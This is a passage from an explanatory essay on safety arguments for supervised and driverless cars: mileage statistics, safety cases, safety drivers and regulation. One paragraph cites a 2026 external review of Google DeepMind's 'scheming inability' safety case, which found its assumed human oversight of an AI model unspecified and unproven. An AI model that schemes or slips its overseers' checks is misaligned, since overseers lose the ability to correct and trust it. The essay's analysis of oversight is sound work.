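Applying their method to the 90% case with one death instead of none raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable assumption is now that a car meeting its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car has missed that goal.

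### Bootstrapping from safe operation

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first day of service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, instead ask how much further a fleet can drive, after a period without accidents, before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit.

Their calculation starts with the probability that the automation has no dangerous faults. If this is 92%, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that there will be no accident, the fleet can drive five times as far as it already has. The method again assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

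Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a mass-market car is free of faults. For a short early trial, they rely instead on confidence that the accident rate is very low. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident of that rate and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident, which allows three times as much driving as the cars have already done. One car drives for a month without an accident, then three cars drive for the next month and nine for the third. These 13 car-months allow another 39, or just over four months of driving for nine cars.

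A growing fleet uses up its mileage allowance faster. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, an allowance of five times the distance already driven lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has been operating.

The method requires the car and its use to stay the same, unless the company can show that any changes do not reduce safety. The use of a supervised car changes if drivers pay less attention as they get used to the automation, even if the software stays the same. A single accident also removes all the confidence the fleet has built up. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the early operation of mass-market cars, and for vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places such as mines.

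In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that this kind of reasoning exposes road users to undue risk, including when it starts from the belief that a system is probably perfect. He makes the same objection to phased releases of software updates. If the decision maker in the example was too optimistic and should have been 50% confident instead of 80%, the chance of an accident during the next stage could be about 30%, three times the chosen limit.

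Koopman suggests bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on miles driven. Before adding cars, a company might then have to show that its supervisors had stayed attentive and that no unforeseen kind of hazard had appeared. Bishop and colleagues could reply that companies already expand their fleets gradually, and that a calculation at least limits the pace. But the calculation limits the risk only if the initial belief is sound, and other road users bear the consequences if it isn't.

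### Removing the supervisor

As with Tesla's monitored robotaxis, supervised miles are evidence about the car and the supervisor together. Better supervisors make those miles weaker evidence of how the car would perform alone.

A company needs an upper bound on q to predict that a supervised car will be safe, but it needs a lower bound to infer from the supervised crash record that the car would be safe alone. An estimate of q that is cautious for one purpose can therefore be too optimistic for the other. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, assumptions that are conservative for one safety measure can be optimistic for another.

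They also calculate how much evidence carries over when a company changes the software or moves to another city. If a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

Removing the supervisor is a much larger change and will probably make the car less safe. If an assessor with the same initial beliefs is no more than 10% confident that the driverless car is at least as safe as the supervised one, this method provides no assurance, however many supervised miles the fleet has driven. The company would need evidence about the automation itself, such as a count of the hazards its supervisors caught.

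A falling disengagement rate isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues point out that even if the software has improved on average, the latest update may have made it worse.

### A safety case that relies on a safety driver

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) is the abridged public version of a safety case for trials in south London. The developer, FiveAI, planned to carry invited passengers in converted Ford Mondeos between Croydon and Bromley, on a seven-mile route with a 30 mph speed limit.

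TRL, a British transport research company, calls the safety driver the "primary mitigation" for the risks of automated operation. The driver had to take over if the car met conditions it was not designed for or failed to perform as expected. A test engineer in the passenger seat monitored the automated system and told the driver to disengage it if there was a problem. FiveAI limited driving time, trained its drivers on a track and on the road, and kept the cars' factory safety features on, including emergency brake assist.

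These precautions compare well with Uber's in Tempe, where the operator worked alone with the factory braking switched off. But TRL doesn't report how often FiveAI's drivers caught the automation's errors. It lists driver distraction among the main risks and concludes that the precautions reduced every identified risk to a tolerable level.

British safety practice allows this kind of argument because it aims to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally means adding precautions until further ones would cost far more than they were worth. A company can make that case without estimating a crash rate. This may be adequate for a few cars on a slow, fixed route, but the expected number of crashes grows with mileage, so a large fleet would need stronger evidence. TRL also belonged to the project's consortium, which weakens its claim to be an independent assessor, although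 the insurer Direct Line Group took part in the approval process.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raised the same objection to a safety case from the AI developer Google DeepMind. The safety case assumed that human oversight of the company's model would work at least as well as oversight of employees. They found that it did not specify this oversight in practical terms or show that the oversight was effective.

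### Alternatives to crediting the human

If a company can't show that its supervisors are reliable enough, it can claim a smaller hazard reduction factor and change the car or its operation to make up the difference. For example, a car that produces one hazard per 5,000 miles needs a factor of 100 to reach one crash per 500,000 miles. If the company's trials support only a factor of 10, the customary limit in the process industry, those changes must provide the other factor of 10.

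If the company avoids a few difficult roads that account for four-fifths of the hazards but little of the mileage, the hazard rate falls to about one per 25,000 miles. If automatic braking then prevents half of the crashes that the supervisor misses, the car meets its target. This works only if the supervisor still catches nine in ten of the remaining hazards.

The company has other options, each with its own limits.

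| Change | Benefit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic braking on | It can prevent crashes the supervisor misses | The same fog may affect both |
| Lower the speed from 45 to 25 mph | Braking distance falls by more than two-thirds | Faster traffic may approach from behind |
| Use two people | The second can notice a hazard or a distracted driver | Each may rely on the other |
| Shorten shifts | Drivers get less tired | Attention can decline within 15 minutes |
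| Make the car stop itself | It doesn't depend on a prompt human response | The car must detect the problem and find a safe place to stop |
| Limit where it drives | The supervisor faces fewer difficult hazards | The car must stay within the limits |

The best safeguard depends on why supervisors miss hazards. A second person may help if the driver is looking at a phone, but not if a pedestrian steps out too close for anyone to react. Lower speed or automatic braking would be more useful in that case.

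Stopping isn't always safe. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then dragged them along the road while trying to pull over. Other robotaxis have stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles.

Limits on where the car drives also need enforcement. If a manufacturer only tells customers to avoid certain roads, the limit still depends on their judgement. Preventing the automation from engaging on those roads removes that dependence, though the car must also cope if conditions change suddenly during a trip.

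### What regulators require

The main American, British and UN rules set duties for supervisors and for the companies that rely on them, but none sets a maximum acceptable miss probability or requires a company to measure one.

US federal regulators don't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can pursue a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency looks for a specific problem behind a pattern of incidents and has not historically considered a vehicle's overall risk balance. If drivers miss many different kinds of hazard, with no clear pattern, the car might therefore avoid a recall despite a high crash rate. NHTSA can act when the pattern is clear, as it did before Tesla's 2023 recall to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, but only after people have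 crashed.

California regulates autonomous vehicle testing through permits. Companies begin testing with safety drivers, whom they must train. The drivers must monitor the car and be ready to take control immediately. The rules cover the drivers' training and conduct but don't address how many hazards they catch.

UN Regulation 157 has a ten-second rule for takeover requests and also requires a Level 3 car to check that the driver is available. Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and warn a driver who stops paying attention. Both regulations reduce the chance that an inattentive driver goes unnoticed, but a driver can pass the monitoring checks and still miss a silent failure.

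The government's code of practice for trials in Britain tells companies to have procedures that keep safety drivers fit for the task, such as a time limit for each session. TRL followed the 2019 edition. For vehicles that drive themselves, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. A vehicle is travelling autonomously under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, so a manufacturer can't meet the Act's test for self-driving by relying on a person to watch for the car's mistakes.
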